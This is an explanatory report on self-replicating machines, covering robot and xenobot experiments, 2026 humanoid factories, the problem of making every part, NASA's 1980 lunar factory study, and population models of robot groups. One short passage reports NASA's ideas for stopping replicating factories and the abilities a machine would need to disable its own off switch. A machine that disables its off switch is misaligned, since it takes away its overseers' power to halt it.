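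Lipson's group also argued that their robot showed mechanical self-reproduction to be "possible and not unique to biology", according to innovations-report's *Simple but seminal*. Whether four stacked cubes can support that claim depends on how much credit a machine deserves for using advanced parts. The group tried to answer this by treating self-replication as a quantity that could be calculated even for viruses or a beam of light split into two identical beams. The value is lower if the copies are imperfect, the replicator is very simple, or it needs a very particular environment or a lot of outside help. An animal would therefore score much higher than a robot made of two parts. This measure seems more useful than a yes-or-no definition, which would put the Cornell cubes in the same class as animals.

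### Builders made of their own building material

In 2022 Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues at MIT proposed robots that build structures and other robots from the same units, called voxels after the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Each voxel is a small open frame that joins to its neighbours. Unlike the Truss Links in the Columbia study, voxels can also pass power and data to each other. A robot is a short chain of voxels that moves across a structure like an inchworm, carrying more voxels and fixing them in place.

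Such a robot could stop work on a structure to build a second robot, or a larger one that carries more. This only saves time on a big enough job, so the researchers wrote software to work out when a swarm should build more robots. They tested much of this planning in simulation. People made the voxels, including the motors and electronics in those that move, and MIT said at the time that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away. The idea goes further than the Cornell cubes because copying is part of a useful job, but the hardware cannot yet do everything the software plans.

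### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues used living cells as parts. They made xenobots, clusters of genetically unmodified cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. A typical xenobot is a ball of about 3,000 cells. It grows cilia, tiny beating hairs, on its surface and swims for 10 to 14 days before its stored energy runs out.

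The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish 6 cm across with about 60,000 loose stem cells from frog embryos. As the balls swam, they pushed some loose cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop into a new swimming ball over five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Each round took about a week, and the researchers had to change the liquid regularly to limit contamination.

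The balls stopped copying themselves after one generation of offspring in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. Each generation had fewer and smaller balls than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

To prolong the process, the team used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps and varies the best designs. It began with 16 random body shapes and simulated a swarm of nine clusters for each. A shape's score was the number of generations its swarm produced. The program replaced poor shapes with altered copies of better ones, and the researchers repeated the search 49 times. The best shape they could make was a C with a narrow mouth that trapped loose cells and swept them along. The University of Vermont's *team builds first living robots can reproduce* reports that Kriegman compared the shape to Pac-Man and said no human engineer would have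 come up with it. The researchers sculpted the C-shaped parents by hand.

| | Ball-shaped parents | C-shaped parents |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5 | 3 |
| Average generations of offspring | 1.2 | 3 |
| Most generations reached | 2 | 4 |
| Shape of the offspring | Ball | Ball |

The improvement was large, though there were eight trials in total. A fungus cut short the only C-shaped trial with fewer than three generations. The offspring of the C-shaped parents were balls, so they did not inherit the shape that had made their parents better at copying. The computer had improved the first generation, and the benefit lasted a few rounds because larger first offspring tended to lead to more generations.

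The frog cells also carried out most of the replication themselves, since a lump of them will stick together and grow cilia even if a person assembles it. The parent xenobots gathered loose cells into lumps. This step was necessary, because no offspring formed when Kriegman and colleagues left loose cells alone at the same densities. But the xenobots could not make new cells, so the process stopped without a fresh supply.

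The researchers also considered whether such a swarm could do useful work as it multiplied. In a simulation, C-shaped swarms happened to push loose wires into place in tiny circuits, switching on lights. The researchers call this potential "exponential utility", but the number of lights in their model grew with the square of time, much more slowly than exponential growth. The simulation also relied on a steady supply of new cells and circuits.

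### A complete scheme, in simulation

None of these machines worked as von Neumann had described, with a constructor that reads a tape and a copier that duplicates it. Lano designed a mechanical system that does, but has run it only in computer simulations. Its six kinds of machine are made of small blocks. Some blocks push, glue or sort, while others serve as plain building material or as temporary filler that dissolves after use. Lano estimates that about 16 varieties of block would be enough, including versions with different directions and timings, so four bits on the tape can specify any block.

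The design borrows heavily from living cells. Copying the tape and building a machine happen separately:

- **Copying the tape.** A Stick-Maker joins plain blocks into sticks, and a Copier uses them to reproduce the pattern of bumps on the tape.
- **Building from the tape.** A Sorter tells blocks apart by the grooves underneath them. Recyclers load each kind onto a matching carrier, as a cell does with the building blocks of proteins. A Decoder fits the carriers against the tape to put their blocks in order, and a Builder glues the blocks together.

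The simulated world is much easier to build in than the real one. It has unlimited blocks, which move only in whole steps and never rotate. There is no gravity or friction from the surrounding fluid, and glued blocks never break apart. A block does not push if doing so would break something. Real joints bend and jam, so a simulation that leaves this out can test the logic of a design but provides little evidence about whether anyone could build it.

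*Self-Replicating Mechanical Universal Turing Machine* (Lano, 2024) extended the approach to machines that compute. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a universal one can run any program. Lano acknowledges that an earlier self-replicating version worked in principle but was "highly inefficient and impractical". By contrast, the physical robots work in the real world but don't copy a complete description of themselves.

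### "Robots building robots" in Liuzhou

In 2026 several companies opened factories for humanoid robots, and some advertised theirs as places where robots build robots. UBTech, which makes the battery-swapping Walker S2, made the boldest claim. On 12 September it started production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, that can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year. Xinhua reported that a robot can leave the line every ten minutes (*Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China*, 2026).

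UBTech's own humanoids work in its humanoid factory. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unload, stack and move materials there. The plant also produces the Cruzr series, so some of its products help to make more of their own kind. However, final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators, which are lifting devices that a person usually guides. Software that UBTech developed with Siemens schedules the work and distributes materials.

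Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the factory's robots work alongside human staff. It does not break down how much of the assembly each does, so the share done by machines is unknown, and the share done by humanoids is probably small.

The stated speed and capacity are consistent. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots need 100,000 minutes of line time, or about 1,700 hours. That is roughly 208 eight-hour shifts, so one shift a day would be enough. Running day and night all year at the same pace, the line would produce more than 52,000 robots. The stated capacity therefore does not depend on a factory that runs in the dark without people.

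At full speed, the factory finishes a robot every ten minutes, but each one takes much longer to build. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment. The automated warehouse holds 112 finished robots, less than 19 hours of output at that rate.

Capacity also differs from production. UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. At the advertised pace, the new line could make that many in about 154 hours. The plant may well reach full capacity as demand grows, since sales of the larger models were about 20 times those of a year earlier. For now, the number of robots UBTech makes depends on how many it can sell as well as how fast it can build them.

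### XPeng and Agile Robots

The Chinese electric-car maker XPeng launched its own humanoid production line on 8 September 2026. Its humanoid, IRON, went through automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself. XPeng says machines carry out more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPeng's factory may be more automated than UBTech's, but the figure covers only unspecified "core" processes. It also measures the automation of factory steps, which differs from closure because a company could automate every step of assembly and still buy every part.

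XPeng has not announced any role for IRON in building more IRONs. The company plans to use the first robots in its shops and business parks, where they will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. Walking off the production line is a useful test that the finished robot works, but it does not help build the next one.

The line has not yet reached mass production. In September XPeng was aiming for the end of the year, but by late November it planned to start hardware production in January 2027 and launch the robot to outside customers in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that the line is designed to make one robot every two and a half minutes, four times the pace in Liuzhou. A line that opened in Guangdong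 earlier in 2026 was built to make one every 30 minutes, according to China Daily.

The Munich company Agile Robots makes humanoids at Fürstenfeldbruck, just outside the city. The plant attracted headlines like those about Liuzhou, including Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026) and Christa's *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen* ("Where robots build robots in this country", 2026). But people do the final assembly, according to the caption of a photo in Ciupek's *GTC in Berlin* (2026) that shows a person putting together a humanoid's upper body.

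Agile Robots plans to make up to 2,000 small humanoids with the chip company Nvidia in 2027 and offer them to universities and corporate research laboratories, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026). On a visit to the company, Christa found that a shortage of training data holds its robots back more than the AI models do. More robots in laboratories could help ease the shortage. To assemble another humanoid, a robot has to learn many delicate tasks, such as fitting cables and connectors, and somebody has to collect examples of them.

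### What the factories receive ready-made

Factories that make humanoid robots start with finished components. A pilot line in Beijing stores all its parts in a ground-floor warehouse and uses more than 1,000 in each robot, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). If UBTech's robots need about as many, making 10,000 a year would take about ten million parts. China's electric-vehicle industry has helped its suppliers improve the parts that are hardest to make, such as motor systems, ball screws (which turn rotation into straight movement) and precision gears, as tech360.tv notes. Those suppliers in turn rely on other factories, mines and refineries, nearly all of which depend on human workers.

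The factories therefore resemble the Johns Hopkins robot on a much larger scale, but their robots do less of the work of copying themselves. Suthakorn's robot did all the assembly itself, while a Cruzr in Liuzhou delivers materials to other machines and people. Forklifts and conveyors, which do this work in other factories, could probably replace the Cruzrs.

A self-copying system can include several kinds of robot, so it is fairer to judge the whole plant. The Liuzhou plant makes Walkers and Cruzrs, but not the robotic arms, driverless vehicles, worktables or warehouse equipment it uses to make them, so it cannot build a second plant. Neither XPeng nor Agile Robots has shown a factory that can copy itself. These are partly automated factories that make robots, and such factories are not new. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robot arms to build robot arms for decades.

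Humanoids could eventually change this because, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, they might learn many of the factory jobs that people still do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted that the company's Optimus humanoids will one day build more of themselves. Richman noted in *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (2026) that, in September 2026, Musk was targeting 2027 for Optimus. Optimus robots would demonstrate what Musk predicted if they carried out the final assembly of a working Optimus without human hands, though they would still be using motors, chips and batteries made in other factories.

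## Why can no machine yet make all of its own parts?

Factories that build humanoid robots buy motors, chips and batteries because making those parts takes other machines, which contain motors and chips of their own. A machine that copied itself from raw materials would have to make all of those parts and the machines that produce them. Closure measures how much of this a system can make for itself, and the result depends heavily on what one counts.

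Closure by mass tends to be high because a machine's heaviest parts are often its simplest. Suppose a 100 kg robot has a frame of 20 steel pieces weighing 90 kg and 980 other components weighing 10 kg. A workshop that can make only the frame has 90% closure by mass but 2% by number of parts. Planners of space factories use mass because they pay for transport by the kilogram. Freitas and Gilbreath express the same quantity in reverse as the Tukey ratio. This is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything a copy needs, so it is zero at full closure.

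Counting parts can also mislead. William Stevens designed a self-copying machine in simulation with 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 made up its memory. A factory that could make only the memory would have 83% closure by number, but what it made could not move.

Energy closure means that the system can generate enough power, in the right form, to build its copy. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, uses aluminium as a guide to the energy needed. Extracting a kilogram takes about 350 megajoules of heat, so extracting 10 tons with a one-megawatt supply would take 40 days. The parent must also build a power plant for the copy.

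Information closure means that the system can direct all this work itself. Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses prove that full information closure is possible. That seems like weak evidence for a factory, since a virus spreads to computers that already work, while a factory's control system would have to deal with blocked hoppers and broken drills. But people could direct a lunar factory from Earth by radio, so it could lack information closure and still need no cargo.

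### Every tool needs parts of its own

When a factory cannot make a certain part, its designers can add a machine that makes it. That machine may contain further parts that the factory cannot make. Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for this process to end: each part must bring in, on average, fewer than one new part. If a factory starts with P kinds of part and each brings in r new kinds, the full list is

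P + Pr + Pr² + … = P / (1 − r)

With 1,000 kinds of part at the start, the list grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without limit. The study could not determine how small a self-sufficient set of machines might be.

The last few per cent are hardest because they include the parts that need the longest chains of tools to make. A steel bracket needs a furnace and a mould, whereas a chip needs extremely pure silicon, accurate optics and a dust-free room, each of which needs more equipment. Ellery writes that closure, where a machine makes all of its own parts, becomes exponentially harder to achieve with every additional part or material. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* therefore treats closure as a constraint on the whole design, from the list of local materials through purification to 3D printing.

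### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA summer study of 1980 was the most detailed early attempt to design a machine with full closure. Over ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California, the team worked on two designs. One was a factory that would build complete, separate copies of itself. The other, which the team developed in more detail, was a 100-ton seed that would land on the Moon and grow outwards as a disc.

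| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation network | Tell mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level and tow | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separate minerals and extract elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Cast and laser-cut parts, make electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
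| Assembly | Store, join and inspect parts, carry out repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Schedule and control the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply power | 22 |

The estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tons, so 100 was a round figure within a wide range. The lower total is probably too low, because it allows about 0.1 tons for fabrication, and the chip plant alone would weigh 7 tons, according to Freitas and Merkle.

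After landing, robots would put up a small solar array and three navigation stations, level the ground and start paving. They would then move the computer to the centre and build the canopy and the production sectors, starting with chemistry. After one working year, the factory would be 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts. It would then produce 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. In the study's growth table, a working year equals two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time.

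The team also proposed a series of demonstrations on Earth. In phase A, a robot would copy itself from supplied parts. Suthakorn's robot at Johns Hopkins later did this, except that it did not copy its program. In phase B the robot would also make other products. In phase C it would receive only bars, ingots and sheets of metal, and in phase D only soil and ore. Phase C is much harder than phase B because the robot has to make the machines that make its parts.

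### How the study argued for full closure

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable for factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, including chips made on site, but did not require full information closure.

Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro reasoned that all existing machines, if taken apart, would yield a finite number of kinds of part. Making those parts takes a finite number of operations, and so a finite number of machines. This shows that closure, where a set of machines can make all of its own parts, is possible in principle, but the set could be as large as the world's industry.

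The team's calculations were more informative. For each chemical element, it worked out an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of the element for one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

The mass of soil needed to supply an element for each kilogram of machine equals the element's share of the machine, divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction that the factory extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is 10% aluminium needs about 1.6 kg of soil for each kilogram of its mass. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg.

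Because the factory would extract all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one sets the total. The team compared three recipes:

| Recipe | Elements | Soil per kg of product for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of materials, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three passed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil, but the remainder required roughly ten to a thousand times as much. The team reduced its own figure to 45 by designing the factory without many of the rarer elements.

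This is a good argument that the Moon contains the right atoms, but it doesn't show that a 100-ton factory could turn them into working bearings and chips. The study called its figures crude estimates and its design a proof of principle. It concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, but that importing the last 5–10% might be more economical at first.

### What the study said about stopping the factory

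The team suggested two ways to limit a population of large factories. The copied instructions could include a counter that drops by one with each generation and ends replication at zero. People on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power supply of one factory or all of them. The team expected shutting off the power to be fairly easy because a factory generates it in one place, unlike a living body, which generates it in every cell. In von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's scheme, each factory would make three copies and then switch to useful products, and copying would stop after three generations, with 40 factories.

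The team worried more about smaller machines, weighing between about 100 kg and 10 tons, because people might lose control of a large population of them. It considered machines that would hunt and dismantle others, or that would stop reproducing when crowded. It also foresaw that a company might sell a "mule" factory, which lacked a piece it needed to copy itself, and that a black market might then supply that piece.

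The team thought a machine would need at least four abilities to disable its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. The team did not establish whether those four would be enough.

### Four tons per copy

A factory with 96% closure still depends on imports. For a 100-ton seed, the missing 4% is 4 tons per copy. After ten doublings, one factory becomes 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones need 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tons of imports. The last doubling takes 2,048 tons, just over half.

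| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for 1,023 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons |

At Ellery's assumed price of $2 million per kilogram landed on the Moon, 4,092 tons of imports would cost about $8 trillion. That is one twenty-fifth of the cost of sending all 1,023 factories from Earth, so partial closure is well worth having, but the imports needed double each time the number of factories doubles.

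### Starting with cruder machines

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to avoid both a heavy seed and endless imports. The first equipment, which could not copy itself, would build cruder machines, and these would build better ones until the industry could make everything it needed.

The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tons. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid assemblers and a power station. People on Earth operate the robots by remote control. The second generation is made of poor alloys, so it weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. By the third generation, 90% of the mass of the electronics comes from the Moon, though the chips still come from Earth. That share rises to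 95% in the fourth generation, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

Metzger and colleagues ran this plan through a spreadsheet model with different assumptions:

| Case | Landed from Earth | Equipment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Printers run at half their maximum rate | 12 tons | 156 tons, 60 humanoids |
| Printers run at full rate | 41 tons | 40,000 tons, up to 100,000 humanoids |

In a separate test, tripling the robots' assembly time raised the landed mass to about 83 tons, though allowing more time per generation would lower it again.

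The often-quoted 12 tons is the total landed over about 20 years, in a case where the final equipment has only one and a half times the mass of NASA's seed. Those imports equal almost 8% of the final equipment's mass, a larger share than in the example with 96% closure. The advantage comes afterwards, because the industry has reached full closure and the imports stop. Without local chip production, imports would keep growing exponentially.

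The results depend on some generous assumptions. The two cases assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years. The model also assumes that the equipment runs 70% of the time, near a lunar pole where sunlight is almost continuous. If it runs only 40% of the time, final growth falls by more than a factor of ten. Metzger and colleagues left out the costs of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. They presented the model as a rough first assessment, and it is more useful for showing which variables matter than for predicting a date or a price.

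### RepRap and its owners

The best-known partial success on Earth is the RepRap printer, developed by a project led from the University of Bath. Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, printed a set of the machine's plastic parts and assembled them into a second machine, as The Engineer reported in *Machine copies itself*. Sells's *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes the mechanical design and confirms that the copy worked.

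RepRap's own website has said that the machine can make 70% of its parts, but those parts could not print anything without the "vitamins", which are the parts the machine can't make. The project planned to add printed circuits next and then try transistors, but it did not expect the next versions to make chips.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that about 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years. Starting from one machine, that would be about 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months. But according to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), hardly any owners printed other printers, and mass-produced models based on RepRap cost much less than home-made ones.

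### Motors made from raw materials

A robot that could make motors would close a much more important gap, since nearly everything that moves in a factory depends on them. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) made a working type of electric motor largely from raw materials, as they report in *Towards cyclic fabrication systems for modular robotics and rapid manufacturing*. They also built a robot arm designed to assemble modules like its own, and made some basic tools. They were aiming for a "cyclic fabrication system", a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. A casting system, for instance, would have to cast the parts of its own moulding equipment.

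Such a cycle can easily leave something out. Ellery describes a modular machine whose makers cast its plastic parts in silicone moulds. The machine was not required to copy the moulds or the motors' gears, position sensors and microcontrollers.

Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada has tried to 3D-print a motor for use on the Moon. In the ordinary kind, current flows through coils on a rotating core, and the resulting magnetic force pushes against fixed magnets. The group dealt with these parts one at a time:

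1. It printed the core from plastic filled with iron particles.
2. It first printed the fixed magnets from the same material, but they were bulky. It replaced them with strong neodymium magnets, printed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and this smaller motor worked.
3. It printed coils from plastic filled with copper. They carried small currents but melted at the currents a motor needs.
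4. It etched coils from adhesive copper sheet instead, and these worked in a flat motor.

In 2020 the group was still struggling to wind the copper into a small conventional motor and had not finished a fully printed one. People also did much of the assembly. The experiments show that printing can produce most pieces of a motor, but each piece needed a different process or supplier. A self-copying factory would have to copy all of those too.

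### The parts that stay out of reach

Chips are the hardest parts for a machine to make for itself. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. It therefore makes sense to import the chips rather than the machine, at least until the factory is very large. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, the lunar industry first has to make 80 tons of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the original landing, to put up dust-free buildings for chip production.

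Ellery would avoid chips by using vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, which can be made from simpler materials and with far less precision. A basic logic gate takes one or two tubes, so a modest processor with 100,000 gates could need up to 200,000, all of which use power and eventually fail. Such a processor might run a milling machine, but it would be poorly suited to controlling a robot that has to recognise a broken part.

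**Ball bearings** need very hard balls that are round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. 3D printers build objects in layers 0.05 to 0.1 mm thick, which leaves steps on curved surfaces. A self-replicating factory would have to grind and polish the balls, then measure them.

Neodymium **magnets** are hard to supply because neodymium makes up about 27% of such a magnet but only 38 parts per million of the lunar soil in NASA's table. At the study's extraction rate, making one kilogram of magnet would take about 7.5 tons of soil. Some motors need no permanent magnets, and Ellery's first printed version used ordinary magnetic material throughout, which made the motor larger.

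**Batteries** need thin, even layers of reactive materials and a pure electrolyte. Lithium and carbon are also scarce on the Moon. A stationary factory can store energy in other ways. The NASA team suggested using spare daytime power to make fuel, such as aluminium and oxygen, and burning it in generators at night. A walking robot cannot easily carry the equipment for this.

Most modern **sensors** contain chips, so a factory that cannot make chips cannot make cameras either. Metzger and colleagues propose making the structural parts of humanoid robots on the Moon from the third generation, while still importing cameras, computers, motors and sensors from Earth.

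### Errors that build up from copy to copy

A factory that could make every part would still have to make them accurately in every generation. A printer with a slightly bent rail prints slightly crooked parts. If those parts hold the rails of the next printer, that printer inherits the error and adds its own. If each generation adds 0.05 mm in the same direction, the error after ten generations is 0.5 mm, enough to jam many mechanisms. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total after ten generations is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16 mm, but it still grows with each generation.

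Errors do not grow with each generation if the machine compares each part with the original dimensions and corrects it. The remaining error then depends on the accuracy of the measurement. RepRap owners do something similar when they print a test piece, measure it and adjust the settings. Ellery suggests combining printing with milling, which can shave a rough part to its final size. The NASA design also provided for inspection, and its checklist for closure included whether the factory could verify all its own parts.

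The measuring tool must not drift either, or its errors will pass into the parts it checks. Machinists can make flat surfaces without a flat original by working three plates against one another in alternating pairs. A laser can measure length in wavelengths of light, which don't wear out. But precision instruments are usually among the "vitamin" parts that a self-replicating system has to import, so a factory might still import a few accurate gauges long after it can make its own girders.

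Designers can also make small errors harmless, as they did with the self-aligning parts of the Johns Hopkins robot. Digital instructions also tolerate small errors, because a slightly weak 1 still reads as a 1. For errors that flip a bit, *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper from Carleton, proposes error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that a machine can detect and reverse the change before passing the program on.

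### Lunar bricks and oxygen

Recent work on using lunar material concentrates on heavy, simple products. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) reports that several groups have made building elements from imitation lunar soil by heating it until the grains fuse, by using microwaves and by 3D printing. It suggests using them for landing pads, roads, shielding and telescope supports. Such structures could make up most of a lunar base's mass, so making them from lunar soil would raise closure by mass considerably, but it would not supply any motors.

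*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that a device on Mars has made oxygen from carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, while lunar material has so far been converted only on Earth. It also notes that requirements differ by product. A soil cover only has to stay in place, but a pressure vessel must be strong and airtight, and controllers need their own production chains.

Ellery is more optimistic. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) calls self-replication a near-term capability and argues that a machine could build nuclear reactors from lunar resources. The NASA team had rejected nuclear power for its self-copying factory as too heavy and too difficult to replicate. Ellery's design would still import salt, because the Moon has little sodium or chlorine. The factory would recycle the salt, so it would need only a small amount, and withholding it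 could also stop replication.

### Industry as a whole already copies itself

Together, the factories of the United States plainly make all their own parts. An engineer named Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, argues that they must be able to produce more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" So no law of nature prevents a set of machines from reaching full closure in materials and energy.

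Freitas and Merkle also point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, which took in ore, coal, timber and rubber from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations and produced finished cars. They credit it with nearly 100% closure in making cars. But the complex did not build another River Rouge, and closure is much easier to achieve for a product than for the factory that makes it.

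Industry includes people, but Freitas and Merkle count a system that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating, whoever controls it. This is reasonable as a definition, and it matches the NASA team's view that a factory with human residents could still replicate. But workers also fit cables, clear jams and notice when something sounds wrong, and a robotic system would need machines to do all of that.

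The industrial economy proves that closure, the ability of a system to make all of its own parts, is possible, but it gives little indication of how small such a system could be. It draws on dozens of chemical elements and an enormous number of specialised factories. Engineers could try to shrink it into a seed, as NASA did, or leave it at full size and replace its workers with robots. Using robots would require no new way to make chips or bearings, since the factories for those already exist, but the speed of this approach would depend on how quickly the whole automated economy could expand.

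## How does repair or copying help a group of robots survive losses?

Repair keeps a group of robots working longer, and copying replaces the robots it loses for good. If a group copies itself faster than it loses machines, even a handful of survivors can usually rebuild it. But that holds only if the machines fail independently, and robots in a group often hinder each other or share a weakness. No group of robots can yet copy itself from raw materials, so the case for copying rests on mathematics from population biology. The evidence on failures comes from robot swarms, most of them simulated, and from driverless taxis.

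### One robot and its repairs

Availability is the share of time for which a repairable machine works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or 99%. Halving the repair time to 5 hours raises this to 99.5%, exactly as much as doubling the time between failures would. A robot that breaks often can therefore still be useful if it recovers quickly.

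Early field robots did far worse. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, cite a 2003 survey that followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years and found an average of eight hours between failures. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, cite the same survey as finding that field robots were out of action about half the time. By the formula, repairs therefore took about as long as the working time between them. Today's robots may well do better.

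### A store of spares

Suppose 50 robots repair themselves by exchanging modules, and each repair uses one spare. If each robot fails every 1,000 hours on average, the group has a failure about every 20 hours, and a store of 100 spares lasts about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks. After that, every failure permanently removes a robot. Half the group is gone about 700 hours after the spares run out, and 90% is gone after about 2,300 hours. A second store of 100 spares would only delay this decline by another 2,000 hours.

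Delaying a group's failure may be enough for a mission of fixed length. Stancliff and colleagues calculated the odds of success for a simple Mars mission in which two robots had to be working after a six-day journey.

| Team | Chance that the mission fails |
|---|---|
| Two robots that cannot be repaired | 3.2 in 1,000 |
| Three robots that cannot be repaired | 8 in a million |
| Two robots that can repair each other, with one spare module | 6 in a million |

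The spare module did slightly better than a whole spare robot, which would cost around $100 million to send to Mars. Better components alone would have given similar odds only if the modules lasted about 300 times as long. The calculation somewhat favours repair, because it assumes one spare can replace any of a robot's three modules and ignores the burden of carrying it.

A robot that stops to fix another delays its own work and may break in the process. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, modelled teams whose members repair each other and found situations in which the ability was unlikely to be worthwhile.

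Few real robots can repair one another. Davis (2016), in *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair*, knew of only three projects in which modular robots of mixed types could repair a teammate. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, found that available robots still generally could not repair themselves or each other in the field.

### A group that makes its own replacements

A group that copies itself has no fixed store to run down. The standard model for this is the birth-and-death process, which Bansaye and Méléard (2015), in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*, analyse for living populations. Applied to robots, it gives each machine an average copying rate b and a rate of permanent loss d. Starting from N0 machines, the expected number after time t is

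N(t) = N0 × e^((b − d)t)

If each machine makes one copy a year on average (b = 1) and has a loss rate of 0.5 a year, the population doubles about every 1.4 years.

An average can hide a good deal of bad luck, since a small group may lose its last machine before it has made enough copies. To find the risk for a single machine, let q be the chance that it and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event is either its loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a new copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a copy there are two machines, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

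q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the chance of dying out is d/b. Otherwise the line is certain to die out eventually, even if b and d are equal and the expected number stays constant.

*Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015) extends this to larger groups. In its model, each starting individual founds an independent line, so their chances of dying out multiply, giving (d/b)^N for N survivors. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, a single survivor's line dies out half the time, but a group of ten dies out only about once in a thousand. The risk depends heavily on the margin between copying and loss. If d were 0.9, ten survivors would die out 35% of the time, and it would take 66 to bring the risk down to one in a thousand.

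A large group can therefore recover from enormous losses. If a disaster destroys 99% of a million machines, the remaining 10,000 have practically no chance of dying out by bad luck. They need 6.6 doublings to restore the original number, because 2^6.6 is about 100. At 1.4 years per doubling, that takes just over nine years.

Copying raises b, and repair lowers d by making otherwise permanent losses temporary. The table shows the effect for machines that each make one copy a year and break down twice a year.

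| Share of breakdowns repaired | Permanent loss rate per year (d) | Population | Chance that one survivor's line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Shrinks | Certain |
| 50% | 1 | Stays level on average | Certain |
| 75% | 0.5 | Doubles every 1.4 years | 50% |
| 90% | 0.2 | Doubles every 10 months | 20% |

Without repair, these machines would disappear despite copying themselves every year. Repair also gives them more time to copy. If a machine with b = 1 were out of order half the time, like the early field robots, it would make only half a copy a year. With d = 0.5, copying would then only replace the machines lost, and the group would not grow.

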